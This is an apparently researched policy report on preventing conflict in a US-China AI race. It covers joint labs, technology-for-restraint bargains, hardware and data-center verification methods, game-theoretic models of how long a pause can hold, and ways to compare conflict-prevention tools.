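AI most resembles aircraft between the world wars, which is a discouraging precedent. The INF Treaty is more encouraging, because negotiators made a deal possible by changing what inspectors could see. Doing the same for AI would depend on methods of checking chips and data centers.

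Weapons' resemblance to civilian technology causes a second difficulty. Coe and Vaynman point out in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could easily have checked compliance, because they would not have had to tell tanks from tractors. But every country would have lost the economic benefits of cars and trucks.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) make the same argument about AI in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because a government that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines, faster science and economic growth, whereas one that builds fewer nuclear weapons can spend the money on housing or hospitals.

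That is too strong if governments can limit only some kinds of AI. Suppose a complete pause would reduce a country's civilian benefits by 30 and its expected losses from war and accidents by 20. The country would refuse. If a ban on only the most dangerous systems would reduce the benefits by 5 and the losses by 10, the country should accept it. The argument is strongest when a country can't separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones, which may be true of a single model that can do almost any intellectual work. Even then, a pause might only delay the benefits.

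### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China develop AI together. They argue that because copying a finished model costs almost nothing, the laggard would catch up immediately if the leader shared its best model, and neither could dominate the other. But a simple promise to share would not be credible, because a government could hand over one model and secretly keep a better one.

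Their solution is a joint laboratory that stays ahead of every other AI developer. It would merge a leading company from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the two governments would direct their AI investments to it. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because the same model is of little use to a country that can run far fewer copies of it.

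If this worked, neither country would have to give up civilian benefits or fear that the other was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and both would be under less pressure to cut corners on safety. Deliberately sharing the most valuable secrets would also remove part of the trade-off between transparency and security.

A joint laboratory would not remove the need for verification. Either government could secretly improve the joint model and end up with a better one than its partner had. The joint laboratory's greater resources would make this harder, but a secret project would not have to match them if it could start from the laboratory's latest work. Each side would also have to check how much computing power the other had, including for military use. If the partnership collapsed, both countries would have very capable models and the same reasons to race as before.

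The proposal also requires an unusual amount of political trust. Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to pool their best researchers and chips, but the United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager study a less demanding bargain, in which the leader stays ahead. The laggard stops trying to build the most powerful AI, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. Some historians doubt that the United States saw the treaty as a bargain, but the countries without nuclear weapons insisted on access to civilian technology before accepting it.

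In the model, two countries each decide in every period whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces an ordinary AI discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both countries. Any discovery might lead to transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the other country. Until then, ordinary discoveries also bring benefits. Suppose each is worth 0.9 per period, and the leader has five while the laggard has three. The countries split the value of the three they share, so each receives 1.35. The leader also receives 1.8 from the two that only it has.

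Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays at two discoveries. The leader keeps the discovery that produces transformative AI to itself. The laggard saves the cost of research and gets technology that the leader has already tested, and both countries suffer fewer accidents. If either breaks the deal, they return to racing.

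Whether the countries accept the bargain depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop racing even without a bargain. If they are worth more, it may keep doing research however far behind it is. A leader that worries about accidents may still share technology with a distant laggard to get it to stop. A leader without that worry shares only if the laggard is close enough to threaten its lead, and the laggard accepts only if it is far enough behind to have a poor chance of winning. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no bargain is possible, whatever the gap between the countries.

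In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only when the gap is two discoveries. The laggard would rather race if the gap is one, and the leader would rather keep its discoveries if the gap is three or more. Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When the harm from losing the race falls from 4 to 1 per period in the same example, the leader won't share at any gap, because it has less to fear from racing.

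Sharing technology with the laggard can persuade it to stop racing when payment alone would fail. If the leader only sends money, its lead grows until the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse to stop racing. Sharing technology partly solves this commitment problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise.

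The bargain can also survive poor monitoring. Stafford and Trager consider one case where the laggard can do research in secret and another where the leader can hide its discoveries. In each case, some bargains fail but others hold. For example, secret research may not be worthwhile for the laggard if transformative AI is probably far away. This is encouraging for AI, where monitoring would be difficult, but in each case only one side can hide what it is doing.

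The model leaves out war, which is a serious limitation when applying it to rivals like the United States and China. A laggard that accepts the bargain agrees to let its rival reach transformative AI first. If the laggard expected its rival to use that power to dominate it, it might prefer a preventive attack, however much ordinary technology it received. Many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons had allies to protect them, and none was a superpower's main rival. China could hardly rely on an American promise of protection.

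Governments would also have to decide what counts as one discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could instead hand over all its research up to a certain date, or release particular advances on a schedule. Either would be easier to define, but the laggard would still need a way to tell whether the leader was holding anything back.

Timing may be the greatest obstacle. The version of the bargain that requires a moderate gap works only if each discovery is unlikely to produce transformative AI. If governments expect transformative AI within a year or two, the leader will soon have nothing more to offer, and the laggard has little reason to give up its chance of winning.

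## Can better verification technology make an AI agreement hold?

Engineers are developing ways to check chips and data centers without exposing a country's other secrets. Most of these methods are unfinished, and growing computing power could make even good ones inadequate.

### What would inspectors have to check?

An agreement could limit how many AI chips a country has, where it keeps them, how large a model it trains, or how it uses the finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country has described its declared work accurately, and that it is doing no undeclared work, either in a data center they know about or in a hidden one.

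Chips are the easiest part to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore record every new chip.

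Training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, are harder to check because the same chips can also run models for customers. Research may be the hardest to check. A discovery that lets a developer train the same model with half the chips would weaken any limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including reviews of training code, search warrants and protection for whistleblowers. Scher warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

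### Declarations and visits

The simplest method is for each country to declare its data centers and let the other send people to count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately. They also argue that access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code on a computer has less need for a device that checks it secretly, but rivals are especially reluctant to grant such access.

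Visits reveal nothing about sites that a country has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centers holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and the other 4.5 million belong to Chinese owners, smaller companies or unidentified owners. Governments could find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and could not demand records.

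Small data centers would remain hard to find. Satellites reliably detect those that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, more of the sites that matter will be too small to find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of an agreement do. Monitored sites should stay manageable, because inspectors who can't tell what the chips are doing can insist on turning them off.

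Whistleblowers and interviews could help expose hidden sites. Neither requires new technology, but Baker and colleagues point out that success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

### Monitoring what the chips do

A country could also log the work its chips do and let inspectors check that the entries account for all of the chips' capacity. If the entries cover only 80 percent of the available hours, the rest could hide a banned training run. Inspectors can use sensors to estimate from power use how hard the chips are working, and they can rerun some of the logged jobs to see whether the results match. The reruns would have to take place in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

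*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would reveal less. It sits on the cables connecting a data center to the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they choose some at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a sealed facility, which checks the data without showing them to the inspectors. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, checking 3,200 gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

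The operator can see everything the device sends to the inspectors, and so can confirm that it sends only hashes. A country could still run a banned job inside the data center, but it would struggle to get the results out through the monitored cables. The design does not help find hidden data centers, and inspectors would still need to guard the building. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, though they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

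Mathematical proofs could, in principle, replace much of this equipment. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computer ran a particular program without revealing the program's secret data. Neither side would need to trust the other's hardware, but according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs still take a lot of computing power to produce for AI.

### Chips with built-in guarantees

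Some AI chips can already run a program inside an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip uses secret numbers that its manufacturer built in to sign a statement identifying the program. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that this guarantee fails if the secrets leak or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to vouch for its chips. China would therefore have to trust an American company if the chips came from Nvidia, Intel or AMD.

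*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that enclaves on AI chips could not yet cover work spread across several chips, and the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. Checks on how people use finished models are also at an early stage. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that only one supplier offered even part of what a regulator would need to confirm which model had produced an answer. It estimated that companies could adapt existing technology to do this within two or three years if a regulator required it.

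A more ambitious idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a second processor sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip. It checks whether the chip is following agreed rules and can block work that breaks them. Governments could update the rules later.

Each government would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals could design it together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000 devices and somebody had tampered with 1,000 of them, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one tampered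 device.

A simpler feature would let a chip report its location. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track advanced chips to stop smugglers from taking them to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The US chip industry's trade group has called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). China may be slow to accept location tracking as a neutral part of a treaty if the United States has first used it to enforce export controls.

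| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays secret | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and visits | Number and location of declared chips | What the chips compute | Possible now |
| Power sensors and reruns | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' capacity | Code and data, if the facility for reruns is secure | Needs research and trusted facilities |
| Hashes of network traffic | Whether the declared work matches what entered and left | The content of the traffic | Design only |
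| Enclaves | Which program ran | The data it used | On sale, but not ready for a treaty |
| FlexHEGs | Whether the chip followed the agreed rules | Most other details of its work | In development |
| Location reports | Roughly where a chip is | What it computes | Technically possible, according to Foster's account |

### Plan A

The best-known proposal for a pause that relies on such methods is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040 after using the time to make more advanced AI safe.

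Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes a plan in which the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They would then move the chips to data centers that both sides could audit. The technology to monitor these sites would take one or two years to prepare.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the world had 20.2 million chips, governments would miss about 300,000, which is fewer than smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. The estimate therefore assumes that governments can trace many chips that export controls failed to stop. The project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage with the hidden chips.

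According to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Those who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

### An agreement with a clock

Plan A's pause would last five years. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) shows why a pause that is safe at the start may become harder to maintain, even if both countries comply.

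Gan imagines a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. This help fades as the follower closes the gap, so if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months, not six, to catch up.

Suppose both countries now pause their work on more capable AI but keep adding chips, so that computing power doubles every six months. The longer the follower waits, the more computing power it has if it secretly restarts. It needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the beginning, but only 5.74 months if it waits until month 24, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. The leader's response window, the time it has to react after its rival secretly breaks the agreement, has therefore shrunk by more than half.

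Gan assigns a value to each outcome to work out when this would end an agreement. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if its rival finds out in time and restarts, both return to the race and get 1. When the chance of discovery is 32 percent, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Inspectors therefore need at least a 32 percent chance of finding a secret program within the response window.

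If inspections would reveal such a program at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Since a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need about 6.89 months to have a 32 percent chance of finding the program, a period Gan calls the critical window. If the cheater could catch up any faster, deterring it would require more monitoring than the agreement is worth.

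| Month of the pause | Months a cheater needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Both countries prefer the pause to a race until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

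The two countries could extend the agreement by doing the same amount of safety research during the pause and letting each other verify it. In Gan's example, this lowers the risk of disaster under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. That makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, which shortens the critical window to 5.44 months, so the agreement can last until month 25.5.

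Cheaper monitoring would help more. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is 3.45 months and the agreement can last until month 31.8. By then the 36-month pause is so close to ending that the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.79 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start, so the countries never reach an agreement.

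### Evenly matched rivals

An agreement is harder to sustain between countries with similar computing power. A follower with the same computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag. Deterring it from breaking the agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost, but one could if that cost were halved.

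If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not enough to win. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a cheater needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but no agreement is possible if six months is enough.

This is a problem for Plan A, which aims to let other countries catch up with the leader so that nobody has a monopoly on AI. None of the agreements in Gan's examples lasts the 60 months that Plan A's pause requires. But a cheater under Plan A might have only the chips that inspectors missed. If it could not get more, the growth in computing power behind Gan's time limits would largely stop.

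Kokotajlo also wants governments to be able to destroy data centers built after the deal if the deal collapses, so that nobody can race faster than before. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centers could tempt a government to seize or destroy them first, or to act on a false alarm.

### How far to trust the dates

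Gan chose the values of winning, losing and monitoring to illustrate the model, and says there is no evidence to guide some of them. The results change a lot with different assumptions. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement in the main example lasts only until month 10.9. If the leader needs a month to restart its program after discovering cheating, the agreement lasts until month 14.8.

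Whether the agreement can last also depends on the assumed risk of disaster. The main example puts that risk at 40 percent in a race and 10 percent under a pause, while Gan's simulations of AI development give 80 percent and 2.3 percent. With Gan's figures, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can last only from then until month 10.4.

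The example also assumes that a follower wins by overtaking a paused leader. If winning meant being first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, cheating would fail, because the leader would still build it first after its scheduled restart. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, though real ones might. Even when monitoring is just good enough to make cheating unattractive, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of not being caught. A government that feared for its survival would want a much higher chance of catching a cheater.

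Gan's general result is more robust than the dates, because the response window shrinks as computing power grows in every variation where the window starts above zero. Negotiators could therefore require faster detection as a pause goes on, or limit the growth in computing power.

### Adding the cost of being watched

Gan counts the money and other resources that monitoring takes but leaves out the security risk of being monitored by a rival. Coe and Vaynman describe this risk as one side of a trade-off between transparency and security. For AI, it may matter more than the price of the monitoring equipment, which would be low compared with the price of the data centers if Kokotajlo's figures are right.

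A simple extension of Gan's example shows how much secrecy could matter. Monitoring has a resource cost of 27 for each unit of *m*. Suppose exposing secrets adds a security cost of 20 for each country, for a total of 47. The critical window then rises to 12 months, so an agreement is barely possible at the start and fails soon afterwards. If a more private method raises the resource cost to 32 but cuts the security cost to 5, the total falls to 37 and the agreement can last until about month 9. Paying more for equipment that reveals less can therefore make an agreement last longer.

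This calculation counts only the direct harm from losing secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the loss can also tempt the rival to attack, so the benefit of privacy could be larger than calculated. Plan A would reduce the number of research secrets by having developers publish how they train their models. Inspectors would then have less to steal, but the leader would first have to give up much of its advantage.

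The more private verification methods require governments to put more trust in technology. A government can understand what a visiting inspector does and can stop the visit, but it may find it much harder to confirm that a sealed processor has no hidden flaw. The design by Cankaya and colleagues is promising because it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. If governments doubted even that design, they could combine several methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

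### Cooperative AI or arms control?

Verification research is part of both cooperative AI and arms control. A device that lets a government prove it is keeping a promise is a commitment tool, like those that cooperative AI researchers study, and it is usually meant for agreements that limit what states build. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A, at its most basic, "an arms control deal".

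Verification researchers mostly come from AI governance, computer security and hardware engineering. Baker's co-authors include researchers from RAND and the University of Bristol, and Cankaya's team includes members from the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab and the nonprofit SaferAI. Most of their problems, such as how to tell whether a chip is genuine, differ from the bargaining games in earlier sections, in which two agents try to agree on a fair split.

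Much of the known funding comes from philanthropists. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million and listed a treaty between the United States and China as one possible use. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* invited proposals for flexHEG prototypes. The British agency ARIA commissioned Aarne and Petrie's report and is helping to pay for the Cooperative AI Foundation's new program, so verification and cooperative AI research share a funder.

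These sums can pay for prototypes but not for equipping the world's data centers. Commercial demand might help, as IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* suggests that companies could use the same technology to prove that a model had passed safety tests, or to protect it from theft when they export it. But designs made for customers may not withstand a hostile government. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial chipmakers often compromise on security to release products quickly.

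### Does verification or political will come first?

Baker and colleagues argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't check that others are doing the same. In 2025, when an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about a pause, he wondered whether China would pause too. Good verification would address that concern, and Scher and Thiergart think it could prompt agreements, as they say it has before. The Cold War offers some support for this view, since satellites helped make the 1972 nuclear limits possible.

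By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. If they are right, missing technology is not the main obstacle now, and governments that badly wanted a pause could begin with visits, cameras and switched-off chips.

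Friedman makes a similar criticism of Plan A, which he thinks confuses being able to monitor a rival with being able to reach a deal. Another critique, also titled *AI 2040*, calls the plan only half a deal because it explains how governments would make computing power visible but not how they would make decisions together. For example, inspectors might agree on what a model could do while the two governments disagreed about whether it was safe to release.

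In Gan's model, political will and verification can partly replace each other. If governments thought a race carried a 20 percent risk of disaster instead of 40 percent, a race would be worth 1.6, and the gain from pausing would fall from 1.5 to 0.9. The critical window would rise to about 17 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring. Cutting that cost by about 30 percent would make an agreement barely possible again. If governments saw no gain from pausing, they would not agree even if monitoring were free.

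Better verification is therefore unlikely to produce an agreement between governments that both want to race. It matters most when leaders want restraint but fear that a rival will exploit it. Leaders' views could change suddenly after a disaster or a near miss. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001. But Scher and Thiergart expect most technical verification methods to need years of research. If the technology isn't ready when leaders want a deal, they will have to choose between intrusive inspections and an agreement they can't fully check.

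## How could the effect of each approach be measured and compared?

If the United States and China get through an AI race without a war, no test could show whether diplomacy, arms control or cooperative AI research had kept the peace. Analysts can still measure some of what each approach does and combine the results with openly stated guesses.

### Why nobody can count avoided wars

There may be only one AI race, which is too few to test a tool for preventing war the way doctors test a drug, by giving it to some patients and not to others. Suppose a race carries a 4 percent risk of war, and a new tool would halve it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 1,100 races with the tool and another 1,100 without it.

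A single peaceful outcome is very weak evidence that an approach works. Suppose the risk of war is 4 percent without the approach, and an observer thinks the approach is equally likely to halve that risk or to do nothing. After seeing peace, the observer should raise the probability that it works from 50 percent to only 50.5 percent. A war would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 33 percent, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the war.

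### What can researchers measure instead?

| Measure | A result so far | What else must happen before it prevents a war |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate in experiments | Contracts raised AI agents' cooperation score from 7 to 80 percent | Governments use the tool, and something enforces their deals |
| Cost of monitoring | Plan A's equipment might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a data center | Governments want an agreement and can tolerate the loss of secrecy |
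| Chance of detection | If 0.1 percent of records are false, checking 3,200 finds at least one 96 percent of the time | Inspectors also find hidden sites, and governments respond in time |
| Time to answer an incident message | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador in 2001 | Leaders believe the answer and act on it |

Agreement rates are among the least direct measures of whether an approach reduces conflict between states. Researchers can repeat the experiments thousands of times, but the players lose little when talks fail. IFIT's scores for AI advice on conflicts are even less direct, because good advice may not lead to an agreement. In a more useful experiment, retired diplomats would negotiate the same dispute with and without an AI tool, and other diplomats would then judge which deals would survive a change of government.

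The chance of detection is a more direct measure, because it affects whether a state gains by cheating. Two teams could measure it in a drill, with one hiding a practice training run in a network of data centers and the other searching for it. They should record how long the search takes as well as whether it succeeds, since Gan found that the time available to respond can shrink as computing power grows.

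Beijing's response times are the easiest to measure. Washington could send a test message every month without warning and log the replies. But a fast reply to a drill would be weak evidence of how Beijing would respond in a real crisis, when it has sometimes stayed silent on purpose. The share of real but minor incidents in which Beijing replies would be better evidence.

Forecasters could also estimate the chance of war with a verified agreement and without one. The difference between the two estimates would probably overstate the agreement's effect, because governments willing to sign are less likely to fight anyway.

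### A formula for comparing tools

None of these measurements can rank a hotline against an inspection device, but a simple formula shows how they fit together:

reduction in risk = baseline risk × share of paths to conflict addressed × chance of adoption in time × effect if adopted

The baseline is the chance that the race leads to war without the tool. The share of paths is the part of that risk from causes the tool could influence. Adoption counts only if the governments concerned start using the tool in time. The effect is the fraction of the addressed risk that the tool then removes.

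A list of causes helps in estimating the share. RAND summarizes an article by Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak that describes six ways AI could lead to war. The researchers did not match these six ways to tools, so the matches in the last column are rough judgments.

| Path to war | What would happen | Tools that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | A state sees new opportunities for aggression | Verified limits on AI |
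| Preventive war | A state attacks before its rival grows stronger | Verified limits, other credible commitments |
| Cheaper aggression | War costs the attacker fewer lives and less money | Limits on autonomous weapons |
| Upheaval at home | Leaders use a foreign conflict to deflect public anger | None of those discussed |
| Accidents | An AI system takes military action that nobody intended | Hotlines |
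| Distorted decisions | AI gives leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice | Hotlines, better AI advisers |

AI mediation fits more than one row because it could help in any dispute where each side misjudges what the other would accept, whatever its cause.

Suppose the baseline is 4 percent. The other numbers below are also assumptions, chosen to be plausible given the evidence on each tool.

| Tool | Share of paths addressed | Chance of adoption in time | Effect if adopted | Cut in risk, in percentage points |
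|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediation | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Hotline | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Verification | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The hotline is rated likely to be adopted because the United States and China have already announced a channel for AI incidents, but its estimated effect is small because one side may not answer. Verification has a large estimated effect, since it could remove much of the fear behind preventive war, but is rated unlikely to be adopted because few governments would accept the inspections.

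Mediation and the hotline differ in value only because their chances of adoption differ. Verification addresses twice as many paths as the hotline and has four times the effect on each, but the hotline is eight times as likely to be adopted, so the two tie. The tie depends on the particular numbers chosen. If verification had a 20 percent chance of adoption, it would be twice as valuable as the hotline.

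A cut of 0.08 percentage points is a 1 in 1,250 chance of preventing a war, which may still be worth a lot. If a war between great powers would do $10 trillion of damage, the cut is worth $8 billion.

The formula also allows for harm. A hotline could have an effect of zero or less if it encouraged riskier patrols, as could a commitment device if governments used it to make threats. Researchers also can't simply add the three results together, because the tools interact. For example, verification can make hotline messages more believable.

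### What would extra effort add?

The ratings in the table are for finished tools. Someone with $10 million to spend also needs to know the chance that the money would produce a tool that wouldn't otherwise exist. Suppose that chance is 5 percent each for mediation and verification, but only 1 percent for the hotline, because the two governments have already agreed to a channel and have the money to run it.

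| Tool | Cut in risk from the finished tool | Chance that the money brings it about | Cut in risk from the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediation | 0.02 | 5% | 0.001 |
| Hotline | 0.08 | 1% | 0.0008 |
| Verification | 0.08 | 5% | 0.004 |

Verification is now estimated to be five times as valuable as the hotline, and the hotline slightly less valuable than mediation. The estimates for verification and the hotline differ only in the chance that effort succeeds, which is also the number with the least evidence behind it. If a skilled diplomat had a 10 percent chance of making the difference, the hotline would rank first at 0.008.

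Extra effort could also improve an existing tool. Suppose American and Chinese officials agreed on what counts as an AI incident, which raised the hotline's effect from 0.1 to 0.15. The risk would fall by another 0.04 percentage points. A project with a 10 percent chance of producing such an agreement would reduce the risk by an expected 0.004 percentage points, as much as the $10 million for verification.

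### How likely is a war over AI?

The 4 percent baseline is only a placeholder, and researchers disagree widely about the true risk. At one end, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that it would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends this argument.

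Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on this argument, taking the United States as the leader:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. These could range from hacking a data center to nuclear strikes.
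- If that happens, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage and threats hold back AI development, which is not the chance of war. The steps before an American decision to back down have a joint probability of 42 percent, so the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down is about 17 percent. Some of those cases would stop well short of war, since the attacks might be limited to hacking. The 25 percent figure is also sensitive to small changes, falling to 15 percent if each estimate is 10 points lower and rising to 39 percent if each is 10 points higher.

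By contrast, RAND's summary says that all six paths are unlikely to lead directly to a major war, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the danger. This reasoning relies on some of the tools that diplomats want to strengthen. A low baseline therefore doesn't justify neglecting them, and anyone who uses it in the formula should count only improvements on what already exists.

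Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The leader would be the attacker in such a war, so its promises of restraint would have to hold even when its monopoly was in danger. Verification might help if it showed the leader that others had stopped trying to catch up.

The two sides disagree partly about what to count. Hacking a data center would support the MAIM argument but would not be a war by RAND's definition. They also disagree about facts, especially whether superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks that a country would be more than 50 percent likely to gain such an advantage if it were the only one with superintelligence. A reader who had investigated the question replied that the chance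 was below 10 percent, because it is so hard to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. This disagreement alone could lead two careful people to estimates of the risk of preventive war that differ by a factor of five.

Governments' beliefs matter as much as the facts. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues point out that disbelief can have the opposite effect, since leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction won't fight over it. They expect such leaders to change their minds if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in 1962, rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage.

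Changing the baseline alone doesn't affect the ranking. If the risk were 20 percent instead of 4, every tool would cut it by five times as many percentage points. But people who disagree about the baseline usually disagree about one path to war. Suppose the 4 percent consists of 2 percent from fear of a shift in power, 1 percent from accidents and 1 percent from misjudged bargaining. If the risk from fear were really 10 percent, verification would cut the total risk by 0.4 percentage points, five times as much as the hotline. If it were 0.2 percent, as the RAND view might suggest, verification would cut the total by only 0.008 points, a tenth as much as the hotline. So which of the two tools looks better depends largely on one's view of preventive war.

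The strategy someone favors also affects which policies look safe to them. Delaney notes that someone who wants MAIM to work might build data centers far from cities and leave them somewhat open to hacking, so that a rival could sabotage them without killing many people. Someone who wants the United States to win the race would harden them against attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a system of mutual threats and proposes restraint, reassurance and resilience. Delaney thinks research on verification is worth funding on either view, because it keeps an agreement possible.

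### Racing can raise the baseline

So far the baseline has been a fixed number, but governments can raise it by racing. The usual case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that these same assumptions make racing dangerous, because a rival that knows the stakes has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. The racing state would be safe only if the rival did not understand the stakes, could not detect the project or expected to win the race. But supporters of a race already assume that rivals understand the stakes, a project of this size would be very hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win might be right.

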